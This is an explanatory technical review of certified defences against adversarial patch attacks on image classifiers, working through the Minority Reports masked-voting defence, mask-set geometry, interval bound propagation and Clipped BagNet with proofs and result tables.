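# Agreement among masked predictions as a certificate against patch attacks: Minority Reports and the methods that followed

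## Patch attacks, certificates and masks that hide every patch

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has chosen to make an image classifier give the wrong label. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. The attacker may edit a digital file or place a printed sticker in front of a camera.

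One family of defences classifies an image repeatedly, blanking out a different region each time. If the regions are large enough and close enough together, at least one of them hides the patch, wherever it lies. The attacker cannot influence that prediction, which makes it possible to prove, for some images, that no patch up to a given size can cause an undetected error. Such a proof is called a certificate, and McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) were the first to build one this way, in *Minority Reports Defense*.

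### The attack

Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the patch attack in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They optimised a single pattern over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen, and printed it as a sticker. A standard classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, it returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. Most earlier attacks had changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice, whereas the patch was plainly visible and needed no access to the rest of the picture.

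Road signs became the usual example. Someone who cannot get into a car's software can still walk up to a sign, and drivers are used to seeing stickers and graffiti there. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and made a classifier return the wrong label they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. That attack used several stickers, which a certificate against one patch does not cover. But *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports that a single plain black or white sticker in the right place can make a street-sign classifier return a wrong label with up to 90% confidence.

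It is less clear how far this carries over to cars on sale. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large-scale measurement on commercial sign-recognition systems, where attacks developed on other models succeeded much less often than expected. McCoyd and colleagues treat patches partly as a practical concern and partly as a step towards defending against attacks on the whole image.

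The formal version is short. Let x be the clean image and let P be a grid of the same size, with 1 at every pixel inside the patch region and 0 elsewhere. Let δ be any image at all. The attacked image, in the notation of Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, is

x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ δ,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the region x′ equals x. Inside it the pixels can take any valid value. The attacker picks both δ and P, where P ranges over every region of the allowed size anywhere on the image, and knows the whole defence: the network's weights, the masks and the rule that turns predictions into an answer.

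Most papers assume the region is one square. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a common choice is a square covering about 2% of the pixels, or 32×32 on a 224×224 image. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 images, the square is usually 5×5. A guarantee against squares also holds for any shape that fits inside the square, but it does not cover larger patches, so the defender must choose a size in advance.

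### Why surviving known attacks is not enough

A defence's accuracy under a known attack is only an upper bound on its accuracy under the best possible attack. No experiment can try every attack, since a 32×32 patch fits on a 224×224 image in 193² = 37,249 places and the attacker can choose all 1,024 pixels in each. A certificate gives a lower bound on accuracy under the best possible attack.

A defence can become far less accurate once an attack takes it into account. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) re-examined two early defences that came without proofs. Local Gradient Smoothing dampens areas where neighbouring pixels change sharply, and Digital Watermarking finds and removes areas with an unusual influence on the output. When the attack took the defence into account, accuracy against 42×42 patches on ImageNet fell from 78% to 14% for Local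 Gradient Smoothing and from 56% to 13% for Digital Watermarking, even though the patches could only sit in the corners. In tests on object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that attacks designed around the defence still easily bypassed some defences, though at least one held up fairly well.

Chiang and colleagues then gave the first certified defence against patches. It uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each number inside a network could take. For one patch position, every pixel inside the patch gets the interval from 0 to 1, and every pixel outside keeps its known value. The method then computes the intervals layer by layer. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns intervals with centres c and half-widths r into intervals with centres Wc + b and half-widths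 |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. For an activation function that never decreases, the method applies the function to both ends of each interval. If the lowest possible score of the true class at the last layer is at least the highest possible score of every other class, no patch in that position can change the prediction. The image is certified if this check passes for every position.

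This works, but the bounds are loose. Each layer adds up the worst case for every input separately, even when no single patch could cause them all at once. Training the network to keep the bounds tight helps, but it lowers clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked images). The best CIFAR-10 model had 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified accuracy (the share of test images both classified correctly and certified) against a 5×5 patch. The check also needs 784 passes for such a patch on a 32×32 image, one per position, and the number grows with the square of the image's width. Chiang and colleagues thought the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet in that form.

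### What a mask removes

Masking avoids having to reason about the inside of the network at all. Let M be a grid with 1 at every pixel the mask hides and 0 elsewhere. The masked view of an image x is

x_M = (1 − M) ⊙ x,

that is, the image with the hidden pixels set to zero. (A uniform grey does just as well.) The mask covers the patch if M is 1 wherever P is 1. In that case (1 − M) ⊙ P is zero everywhere, and masking the attacked image gives

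x′_M = (1 − M) ⊙ (1 − P) ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ P ⊙ δ = (1 − M) ⊙ x = x_M.

The term with δ has vanished, so the masked views of the attacked and clean images are the same array of numbers, and a deterministic classifier f gives both the same label and confidence. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) write the identity in nearly this form in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, and every method that certifies by masking depends on it.

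The classifier can have any architecture and δ can be anything, but the defender must fix the masks without looking at the image, so that an attacker cannot influence where they go. Digital Watermarking also removed part of the image, but it used the image to decide which part, so an attacker who manipulates that choice keeps the patch in view.

The identity guarantees that the prediction is unchanged, but not that it is correct. A mask may hide the part needed to identify the object, and the prediction is then wrong with or without an attacker.

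In the remaining views, some or all of the patch still shows. McCoyd and colleagues make what they call a very conservative assumption, that the attacker may be able to choose the prediction in every one of these views freely. Real attackers surely have less power, because one pattern of pixels would have to control the predictions in all the views at once, including those where only a sliver of the patch is visible. Under this assumption, some safe images will get no certificate, but no unsafe image will get one. The proof also becomes simpler, since it only requires comparing labels and not propagating intervals.

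### How large and how close the masks must be

The defender does not know where the patch is, so they need a covering mask set, which is a set of masks such that every allowed patch lies wholly inside at least one of them. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives a general method for building one, which is easiest to understand in one dimension.

Take an image n pixels wide, a patch of width p and a mask of width m. The mask starts at pixel 0 and moves in steps of s, so its starting points are 0, s, 2s and so on, with a last mask flush against the far edge at n − m. Suppose the patch starts at pixel j. A mask that starts at a hides it exactly when the mask begins no later than the patch and ends no earlier:

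j − (m − p) ≤ a ≤ j.

This range contains m − p + 1 consecutive whole numbers. Any run of s consecutive whole numbers contains a multiple of s, so the range is certain to include a starting point if m − p + 1 ≥ s, which rearranges to

m ≥ p + s − 1.

The same counting shows that at least ⌊(m − p + 1)/s⌋ masks (the brackets mean rounding down) hide the patch on each axis when it is away from the border. Near the border, part of the range of mask positions falls off the image, but the masks at the two edges ensure that at least one still hides the patch. The axes are independent, so in two dimensions the counts multiply.

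McCoyd and colleagues used masks of width 7 against patches of width 5 and moved the masks one pixel at a time. The formula gives ⌊3/1⌋ = 3 masks per axis, so any patch away from the border fits under nine masks. A patch in the very corner of the image fits under only one, so their statement that nine masks hide the patch wherever it is placed is not quite right.

The guarantee doesn't require nine covers, and moving the mask one pixel at a time takes a lot of computation on large images. Xiang and colleagues therefore start from the number of masks the defender has the compute to run. For k masks per axis, the step s is (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up. With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and k = 6, that is 193/6, which rounds up to 33, and the mask width is m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last mask starts at 160 rather than 165 so that it stays inside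 the image. Six positions per axis give 36 masks. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, also use a grid of 36, for 5×5 patches on 32×32 pictures of road signs.

| Image width n | Patch width p | Step s | Mask width m | Positions per axis | Masks in all | Masks sure to hide a patch away from the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
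| 28 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 22 | 484 | 9 |
| 32 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 36 | 1 |
| 224 | 32 | 1 | 32 | 193 | 37,249 | 1 |
| 224 | 32 | 33 | 64 | 6 | 36 | 1 |

The mask sets in the last two rows protect against the same patch. Using 36 masks instead of 37,249 cuts the computation about a thousandfold, but each mask hides 8.2% of the picture instead of 2.0%, so the classifier has less to work with. Researchers now study how few masks suffice in practice.

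### Detection and recovery

A covering mask set guarantees at least one prediction that the attacker cannot influence. The defender does not know which prediction that is, and the guarantees a defence can provide depend on how it handles this uncertainty.

Certified detection is the weaker promise. It is a proof that every allowed patch on this image either leaves the label correct or raises an alarm, which means the defence reports that the input looks attacked instead of returning a usable label. Suppose a defence classifies 36 masked views of a photograph, returns their label if all of them agree and raises an alarm otherwise. On a clean photograph of a stop sign, it classifies all 36 views as "stop". If an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask hides it, and the defence still classifies that view as "stop". Even if the patch changes the other 35 labels to "speed limit", the views disagree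 and the defence raises an alarm. The attacker can avoid the alarm only by leaving all 36 labels as "stop", which is correct. The photograph is therefore certified without a search for attacks.

Definitions of certified detection differ slightly. Zhou and colleagues require an alarm whenever a patch leads to a label other than the true one, and note that others require an alarm whenever a patch changes the label. The two definitions agree on images that the classifier labels correctly without a patch. On a misclassified image, a patch may leave the wrong label in place, and the second definition then requires no alarm even though the output is still harmful. A defence that raised an alarm on every input would meet either definition but be useless, so a certified-detection figure means little without the clean accuracy next to it.

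Certified recovery is a stronger guarantee than certified detection. It proves that the defence returns the correct label, without raising an alarm, wherever an allowed patch is placed and whatever it contains. Xiang and colleagues report it for 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The difference matters because an attacker can trigger a detector's alarms at will, and a car without a human driver has nobody to take over when that happens.

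Both guarantees apply to a clean image whose true label the tester knows. The 62.1% was measured on a labelled test set, and Xiang and colleagues say explicitly that they do not guarantee the prediction for an individual image in deployment.

Recovery is also harder to achieve with masks. In the stop-sign example, the attacker can make the classifier label 35 views "speed limit" and only one "stop". A clean picture of a speed-limit sign could produce the same count if the classifier mislabels one masked view as "stop". The defence can safely raise an alarm in both cases, but returning the correct label requires distinguishing between them, which is impossible from the 36 labels alone.

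## Minority Reports in 2020 and its grid of masked predictions

Classifiers make mistakes on clean images when a mask hides something important, so a defence that raises an alarm whenever a single masked prediction disagrees with the others will raise false alarms. McCoyd and colleagues reduced these by ignoring isolated disagreements. Their masks overlap so that nine of them hide the same patch, and a label counts only if nine neighbouring predictions support it.

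*Minority Reports* first appeared online in April 2020. A revised version came out that October in *Applied Cryptography and Network Security Workshops* and shared the award for best workshop paper. The two versions treat the edges of the image differently, and the proof holds for every patch position only in the October version.

### From predictions to votes

The paper's worked example is MNIST, a dataset of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. To defend against 5×5 patches, the method slides a 7×7 mask over the image one pixel at a time. In the April version the mask always stays inside the image, so it has 28 − 7 + 1 = 22 positions along each axis and produces 22 × 22 = 484 masked views. For each view the classifier returns ten confidence scores, one per digit, which add up to 1. The method stores each view's scores in a 22×22 array called the prediction grid.

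Let M(i, j) be the mask that hides rows i to i + 6 and columns j to j + 6, counting from 0, and let C be the classifier. Cell (i, j) of the prediction grid is

p(i, j) = C((1 − M(i, j)) ⊙ x, 1 − M(i, j)).

The classifier receives 1 − M(i, j) as a second input so that it can distinguish masked pixels from black ones.

On a clean image, nearly every cell usually has the same top label, with a few scattered exceptions. On an attacked image, most cells may have the attacker's label, but the masks that hide the patch are next to each other, so the cells that the attacker cannot influence form a cluster. A 5×5 patch away from the edge fits under three mask positions along each axis, which makes the cluster 3×3. The defence is named after this cluster because, wherever the patch is, the attacker cannot influence a minority of the predictions, which should still give the correct label.

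The method next examines every 3×3 block of the prediction grid. If all nine cells have the same top label, the block votes for that label, and otherwise it abstains. A 22×22 grid contains 20 × 20 = 400 such blocks, and their votes form the vote grid:

v(i, j) = c, if c is the top label of p(i + a, j + b) for all a, b in {0, 1, 2};

v(i, j) = abstain, otherwise.

If the vote grid contains one class and perhaps some abstentions, the defence returns that class. If it contains two or more classes, the defence raises an alarm. (The printed rule does not settle what happens when every block abstains, but this cannot happen to a certified image.)

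A clean image now causes a false alarm only if the classifier makes the same mistake under nine neighbouring masks. McCoyd and colleagues expect this to be rare, but it is more common than it would be if the mistakes were independent, because all nine masks hide the same 5×5 square. If the part of a digit that distinguishes it from another digit lies in that square, all nine predictions can be wrong together.

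Minority Reports shows a clean MNIST image that causes a false alarm. Most of its masked views are classified as 3, but a cluster in the upper left of the grid is classified as 5. A 5 with a patch in the upper left that turns most predictions into 3 could produce the same pattern, so the defence flags the image.

### Votes by average confidence

The full defence replaces unanimity with a test of average confidence. Write p_c(i, j) for the confidence in class c at cell (i, j). For each block and each class, the method drops the lowest of the nine scores and averages the other eight:

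A_c(i, j) = [Σ p_c(i + a, j + b) − min p_c(i + a, j + b)] / 8,

where the sum and the minimum run over all a, b in {0, 1, 2}. The block votes for c if A_c(i, j) is at least a threshold τ, and abstains if no class reaches it.

Suppose τ is 0.9 and a block has eight scores of 0.97 for the digit 3 and one of 0.10. The average of all nine is 0.87, which is below τ, but the average without the lowest score is 0.97, so the block votes for 3. If two of the nine scores were 0.10, only one would be dropped, the average would be 0.86, and the block would abstain.

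The threshold τ must be high enough that a block cannot vote for two classes. The scores of two classes over nine cells add up to at most 9, so their averages add up to at most 9/8. Any τ above 9/16 therefore prevents a double vote.

In the example of the 3 that looks partly like a 5, the classifier's confidence in the upper-left cluster is below τ = 0.9, so those blocks abstain and the defence returns 3 without an alarm. But as McCoyd and colleagues point out, a patch in an area where the blocks abstain could go undetected, whereas a patch in the lower right would leave behind confident votes for 3 and cause an alarm.

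### The certificate

The proof starts from a clean image whose vote grid holds class c in every cell. When an attacker adds a patch, all nine masks in at least one 3×3 block cover it completely. The nine masked views in that block are then identical to those of the clean image, so the classifier returns the same scores. The block's vote depends only on those scores, so it is still c.

The attacked image's vote grid therefore contains c at least once. The defence raises an alarm if the grid also contains another class, and otherwise returns c. The argument holds for unanimous votes and for average confidence, because under either rule a block's vote depends only on its nine predictions.

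McCoyd and colleagues call such an image certified safe, and certified accurate if c is also the true label. Only certified accurate images count toward the results below.

A single abstention invalidates the proof. The following example uses a smaller, 6×6 grid of predictions and the unanimous rule, with S for "stop", L for "speed limit" and a dash for an abstention. The photograph shows a stop sign, and the classifier gets one masked view wrong, in the top-left corner of the grid.

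```
            predictions       votes

clean       LSSSSS            -SSS
            SSSSSS            SSSS
            SSSSSS            SSSS
            SSSSSS            SSSS
            SSSSSS
            SSSSSS

attacked    LSSLLL            ---L
            SSSLLL            ---L
            SSSLLL            ---L
            LLLLLL            LLLL
            LLLLLL
            LLLLLL
```

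The attacker places the patch where all nine masks of the top-left block hide it, so those nine predictions don't change. In the worst case, the attacker turns the other 27 into L. Every block that contains one of the remaining S cells also contains an L, so it abstains. The other blocks vote L, and the defence returns "speed limit" without raising an alarm. If the corner prediction had been S, the top-left block would still vote S and the defence would raise an alarm.

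A wrong label in the middle of the grid does more damage because it belongs to nine blocks. All nine abstain, which gives the attacker nine patch positions to choose from. Under the unanimous rule, one wrong label among 484 predictions is enough to lose the certificate. Dropping the lowest score lets a block keep its vote despite one such error.

McCoyd and colleagues suspect that many images without a certificate are still secure. In an attacked MNIST image they show, the classifier predicts the true label in the nine cells where the mask hides the whole patch and also in a ring of cells around them, where part of the patch is visible. The proof does not count the ring, because it assumes that the attacker controls every prediction made with any of the patch visible. However, this attack was aimed at an undefended classifier, and an attacker who knew about the voting might shrink the ring.

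### Patches at the edge of the image

The proof requires every patch to leave a full 3×3 block untouched, but in the April version, patches near the edge do not. The following counts are calculated from that version's definitions.

Along one axis, only masks starting at pixels k − 2, k − 1 and k hide a patch starting at pixel k. On a 28-pixel image, the patch can start anywhere from 0 to 23, but the mask only from 0 to 21.

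| First pixel of the patch | Mask starts that hide it | Number of masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 21 | k − 2, k − 1, k | 3 |
| 22 | 20, 21 | 2 |
| 23 | 21 | 1 |

In one dimension, three masks hide the patch at only 20 of its 24 starting points. In two dimensions, nine masks hide it in 20² = 400 of its 24² = 576 positions. The other 176 positions (31%) are less than two pixels from an edge and leave no complete block untouched. If the patch is in a corner, only one mask hides it, and the attacker may control the other 483 predictions.

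Suppose all 400 votes on a clean image are for c. The attacker places a patch in the top-left corner and changes every prediction it can affect to another class t. Under the unanimous rule, the top-left block has one c and eight t, so it abstains, while the other 399 blocks vote t. The defence returns t without an alarm, even though the clean image met the condition for a certificate. The full rule does not prevent this. In the top-left block, it drops the lowest score for t, which comes from the one unchanged prediction, so that block also votes t.

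The attacker doesn't need to control the views in which a mask leaves only a thin strip of the patch visible. To defeat the unanimous rule, the attacker only has to stop every block from voting c and make at least one vote t. Every block contains a mask that starts at row 2 or later and column 2 or later, which leaves at least 16 of the corner patch's 25 pixels visible. An attacker who can change the label whenever 16 or more of these pixels are visible would therefore succeed. This doesn't prove that such a patch exists for any particular network, but the certificate was supposed to rule it out.

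Every patch is hidden by at least one mask, but the voting rule requires nine untouched predictions, and the edge provides fewer. The October version solves this by letting masks extend past the image. Mask positions run from two pixels outside the image on one side to two pixels outside on the other. That gives 26 positions per axis on MNIST, a 26×26 prediction grid and a 24×24 vote grid. *CertMask* (2025), a later masking defence, also allows masks to extend beyond the image.

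With this change, the vote grid has exactly one cell for each possible patch position. Cell (i, j) holds the vote that survives if the patch's top-left pixel is at (i, j). The vote grid of a clean image therefore shows where a patch could be dangerous. The proof covers a patch at every position where the vote is for the correct class, and fails wherever the block abstains.

Unless the April experiments already used masks that extended past the image edge, their certificates cover only patches at least two pixels from the edge. Adding the border votes can lower the number of certified images but not raise it, because the original 400 votes are among the 576 that must all agree. The loss is probably small on MNIST, where the digits sit in the middle of the image and the outermost pixels are mostly blank.

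The defence also depends on the patch being no larger than expected. A 7×7 mask can fully cover a 6×6 patch from only two positions per axis, so only four predictions are unaffected by the patch. That is too few for a block, and the proof no longer applies. Other shapes are less of a problem if the defender knows them in advance. A patch of w×h pixels needs a mask of (w + 2)×(h + 2), and for an irregular shape the mask is the union of nine copies of it, shifted by −1, 0 or 1 pixel along each axis. Sharma and colleagues warn that some of the defence's assumptions might be infeasible in practice, and having to know the patch's size and shape beforehand seems likely to be one of them.

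### Training on masked images

Ordinary image classifiers are not trained on pictures with a grey square in them. McCoyd and colleagues therefore hid a random square of each image every time it came up in training. The square was the same size as the defence's masks. Researchers already used a similar technique, called cutout, to stop networks from relying too heavily on single details.

Minority Reports also gave the network a second input, a grid with 0 for each hidden pixel and 1 for each visible one, and replaced the network's convolutions with sparsity-invariant ones. A convolution computes each feature as a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood of pixels. The sparsity-invariant version uses only the visible pixels and adjusts the sum for how many there are. On an image with no mask, it behaves like an ordinary convolution.

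Masked training barely changed accuracy on whole images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at 92.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 28×28 grey images of clothing, it fell from 94.1% to 93.8%, and on MNIST it rose from 99.58% to 99.63%. These differences are within the variation between training runs.

Without masked training, the defence was "extremely ineffective", though the April version gives no figures. This makes sense because the certificate is strict. A classifier that is right on 99% of masked views still gets about five of 484 wrong, and a few errors in the same block are enough to make the defence abstain. The October version adds that a model which already handles masked images well can be used in the defence without retraining. Later work trained networks specifically to agree under masks.

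### Results on three small datasets

McCoyd and colleagues first measured how large a patch an attacker needs against a classifier with no defence. They optimised the patch's pixels separately at every position on the image to make the classifier return one particular class, chosen from those to which it assigned the lowest probabilities.

On 100 MNIST images, the attack succeeded for 19% of images with a 4×4 patch, 45% with a 6×6 patch and 80% with an 8×8 patch. Where a 6×6 patch succeeded, it worked at an average of 41 of the 529 possible positions. On 300 Fashion-MNIST images, a 5×5 patch succeeded half the time. These figures probably understate the danger, because an attacker who would accept any wrong label has an easier task.

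They then tested the defence on all three datasets with 5×5 patches, the size Chiang and colleagues had used. They ran each experiment four times, each time holding out a different random tenth of the training data (5,000 or 6,000 images) and measuring accuracy on it. An image counts towards clean accuracy only if the defence returns the correct label without an alarm. The table gives results for three settings of τ per dataset, from lowest to highest, next to those for Chiang and colleagues' method, interval bound propagation.

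| Dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Interval bound propagation | 47.8% | 30.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Minority Reports, low τ | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Minority Reports, middle τ | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Minority Reports, high τ | 92.4% | 43.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Minority Reports, low τ | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Minority Reports, middle τ | 93.0% | 69.4% |
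| Fashion-MNIST | Minority Reports, high τ | 93.9% | 42.0% |
| MNIST | Interval bound propagation | 92.9% | 62.0% |
| MNIST | Minority Reports, low τ | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| MNIST | Minority Reports, middle τ | 99.0% | 75.8% |
| MNIST | Minority Reports, high τ | 99.4% | 64.2% |

The standard deviation across the four runs was at most 0.8 points for clean accuracy and 1.1 points for certified accuracy, so the large gaps in the table are not due to chance.

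A high τ makes blocks abstain unless the classifier is very confident. Clusters of wrong predictions then rarely produce a vote, so there are few false alarms. However, blocks that favour the correct class also abstain more often, and any abstention leaves the image without a certificate. On CIFAR-10, fewer than half of the images that the defence classified correctly had a certificate at the highest setting, compared with nearly all at the lowest.

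Lowering τ can turn a correct answer into a false alarm, but not into a wrong label. If the defence returned the correct label at a high threshold, at least one block voted for it, and that block still does so at a lower threshold. Any new votes either confirm the label or contradict it, and a contradiction raises an alarm. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 13.6 points lower at the lowest setting than at the highest, and this drop therefore comes entirely from false alarms. *Background and Occlusion Defenses Against Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Patches*, a Berkeley dissertation that presents the same defence, reports false alarms on 0.2% of clean images at the highest setting. Clean accuracy at that setting is 0.1 points lower than that of the same classifier without the defence.

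Minority Reports had higher clean and certified accuracy than interval bound propagation. But McCoyd and colleagues certified only detection with Minority Reports, while Chiang and colleagues certified recovery with interval bound propagation, and Xiang and colleagues consider certified figures for the two guarantees not directly comparable. The gain in clean accuracy is easier to interpret. On CIFAR-10, Minority Reports kept almost the full accuracy of its network, while the network trained with interval bound propagation misclassified more than half of the clean images.

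### The cost of nine masks per patch

Minority Reports runs the classifier once for every cell of the prediction grid, on every image it receives, attacked or not. It uses the same predictions to classify the image and, if the image is clean and labelled, to certify it. Interval bound propagation needs hundreds of passes to certify an image, but only one to classify it.

The number of classifier calls depends on the image's width and on whether the masks may extend past its edge. The ImageNet row is an estimate for a 32×32 patch and a mask two pixels wider, moved one pixel at a time.

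| Dataset | Image width | Patch width | Mask width | Calls with masks inside the image | Calls with masks past the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 5 | 7 | 484 | 676 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 5 | 7 | 676 | 900 |
| ImageNet | 224 | 32 | 34 | 36,481 | 38,025 |

On hardware that classifies a thousand images a second, a CIFAR-10 image would take less than a second and an ImageNet photograph more than half a minute. McCoyd and colleagues call a step of one pixel prohibitive at high resolution and propose larger steps. The mask then has to grow as well, so that nine copies still hide the patch. The April version gives its width as p + 3s for a patch of width p and a step of s pixels. The October version corrects this to

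m = p + 3s − 1,

which is exactly what it takes to fit three mask positions over the patch on each axis.

Minority Reports gives the example of a version of CIFAR-10 with ten times the resolution, 320×320 pixels, and a 50×50 patch. With a step of 10, the prediction grid stays at 30×30, but the mask has to be 79 pixels wide and hides 6.1% of the picture, compared with 4.8% at the original resolution. The paper does not test how much this would reduce accuracy, and its experiments use images no larger than 32×32. Xiang and colleagues later ran the defence on ImageNet with PatchCleanser's mask set and certified up to 74.3% of images.

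If the defender can run the model only a few dozen times, requiring nine masks over every possible patch position forces each mask to hide much of the image. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, a step of 33 pixels needs eight mask positions per axis, or 64 masks, if they may extend past the edge. Each mask must then be 32 + 99 − 1 = 130 pixels wide and hides up to a third of the image. If one mask over the patch is enough, the masks can be 64 pixels wide at the same step, and each hides about a twelfth of the image.

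## Clipped BagNet and other limits on local evidence, 2020 to 2021

Minority Reports is slow because it classifies the whole image again for every mask. *Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), which appeared in May 2020, a month after Minority Reports, needs only one pass through the network. Michael McCoyd and David Wagner worked on both papers. The newer defence uses a classifier that scores small pieces of an image separately and adds up the scores, and it limits how much each piece can add to the total. A patch can affect only some of the pieces, so if the rest favour the correct label strongly enough, no patch can change the answer.

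### How far a patch reaches inside a network

A convolutional network turns an image into a grid of features, each of which depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a typical ImageNet input, so even a small patch can influence most of the features.

BagNet has nearly the same structure as ResNet-50, but replaces many of the 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 ones. This keeps the receptive field small, because a 1×1 convolution doesn't mix each feature with its neighbours as a 3×3 convolution does. The three usual versions, BagNet-33, BagNet-17 and BagNet-9, are named after the width of their receptive fields in pixels. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge designed BagNet to make its decisions easier to interpret. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) note in *PatchGuard*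 that its use for security came later.

BagNet computes a local logit u_c(i) for every class c at each position i in the grid. It averages these logits over all positions and returns the class with the highest average. An ordinary ResNet averages the features first and then computes class scores, but both steps are linear, so the order does not affect the result.

The number of positions that a patch can reach follows from a count like the one for covering masks. Take one axis, and let the receptive fields be r pixels wide and start at pixels 0, s, 2s and so on, where s is called the stride. A patch of width p that starts at pixel j overlaps a receptive field that starts at a exactly when

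j − (r − 1) ≤ a ≤ j + p − 1.

This range contains p + r − 1 whole numbers. A run of that length contains at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

multiples of s, where the brackets mean rounding up, so the patch reaches at most that many positions along the axis.

BagNet has a stride of 8, so a 32-pixel patch can influence (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8 positions per axis in BagNet-33, or 64 in all. BagNet-33 has a 24×24 grid on a 224-pixel image, so a patch covering 2% of the pixels can influence 64 of 576 positions, or 11%.

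### Why raw scores are unsafe

An attacker who can reach 11% of the positions can change the prediction if the scores have no upper limit. Suppose the true class leads a rival by 5 at every position. The 512 positions outside the patch's reach give it a total lead of 2,560. The attacker can overturn that by giving the rival a lead of just over 40 at each of the other 64 positions, or by putting the whole amount in one of them.

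Xiang and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of each ImageNet picture. The share of positions where the local prediction was wrong rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, but the network mislabeled 99.9% of the images. The patches produced extremely large local logits for the wrong class, and these dominated the average.

Zhang and colleagues therefore passed every local logit through the function

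g(u) = tanh(0.05u − 1)

before adding them up. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. A local logit of 0 becomes −0.76, 20 becomes 0, 40 becomes 0.76 and 100 becomes 0.999. An attacker who raises a score from 100 to a million gains less than 0.001. The curve is steepest at 20, so differences between scores near 20 count for the most, and differences between very high or very low scores hardly count at all.

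### The certificate and a coarser version

Let y be the true class and c a rival. The lead of y over c at position i is

d_c(i) = g(u_y(i)) − g(u_c(i)).

Both terms lie between −1 and 1, so the lead lies between −2 and 2. Let A be the set of positions that a patch in one particular place can reach, and let k be the largest number of positions that any allowed patch can reach. The total lead on the clean image is

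Σ d_c(i) over i outside A + Σ d_c(i) over i in A.

The attacker cannot change the first sum. In the second, the worst they can do is push the lead down to −2 at each position, which makes the sum −2k. The true class therefore stays ahead of c if

Σ d_c(i) over i outside A > 2k.

If this holds for every patch position and every rival class, y has the highest total whatever the patch contains. This proof, like the one for Minority Reports, assumes that the attacker fully controls every position the patch can reach.

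A simpler test ignores where the patch is. Each position contributes less than 2 to the lead, so the positions in A contribute less than 2k in total on the clean image. If the total lead over every rival is at least 4k, the other positions contribute more than 2k of it, which is enough for a certificate.

The simpler test certifies fewer images. With BagNet-33 and a 32-pixel patch, k is 64, so the first test requires an untouched lead above 128 and the second a total lead of at least 256. Suppose the true class leads its closest rival by 0.4 at every position. The total lead is 576 × 0.4 = 230.4, which fails the second test. The 512 untouched positions give a lead of 512 × 0.4 = 204.8, which passes the first. The worst attack reduces the lead to 204.8 − 128 = 76.8, so the image is safe. It fails the second test because the threshold of 256 allows for a loss of 4 at each of the 64 touched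 positions, from a lead of 2 to a lead of −2, when the lead there was only 0.4.

According to Xiang and colleagues, Clipped BagNet uses the first test: it compares the unaffected scores of the predicted class and the second-placed class, and certifies the image if the difference exceeds 2k. The proof holds only if the second-placed class is the closest rival among the untouched positions, which can be a class that comes third on the whole image.

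Checking every patch position takes no further passes through the network, because the test only adds up numbers the network has already computed. With BagNet-33, the affected positions always fit in an 8×8 window, and a 24×24 grid has 17 × 17 = 289 such windows to check.

### What the single pass costs

Unlike Minority Reports, Clipped BagNet certifies recovery and never raises an alarm. It also does not need to choose among several whole-image predictions, because its bound applies to the sum of all the local scores, regardless of which ones the attacker controls.

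Relying only on local evidence makes a classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, BagNet has 56.5% clean accuracy before any clipping, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. A network that adds up scores from small squares cannot use how the squares fit together. Masked agreement does not restrict the network in this way.

When Xiang and colleagues tested Clipped BagNet for their 2020 paper, it certified few images outside the easiest dataset, ImageNette, which contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

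| Dataset | Patch, share of pixels | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 1% | 94.9% | 74.6% |
| ImageNette | 2% | 94.9% | 60.9% |
| ImageNette | 3% | 94.9% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 1% | 49.5% | 13.4% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 49.5% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% (2×2) | 84.2% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% (5×5) | 84.2% | 9.3% |

Clipped BagNet's clean accuracy on each dataset is the same for every patch size because the clipping function does not depend on the patch. The certificate depends on patch size only through k, so the defender can certify the same network against several sizes. Minority Reports needs a new set of masks for a larger patch.

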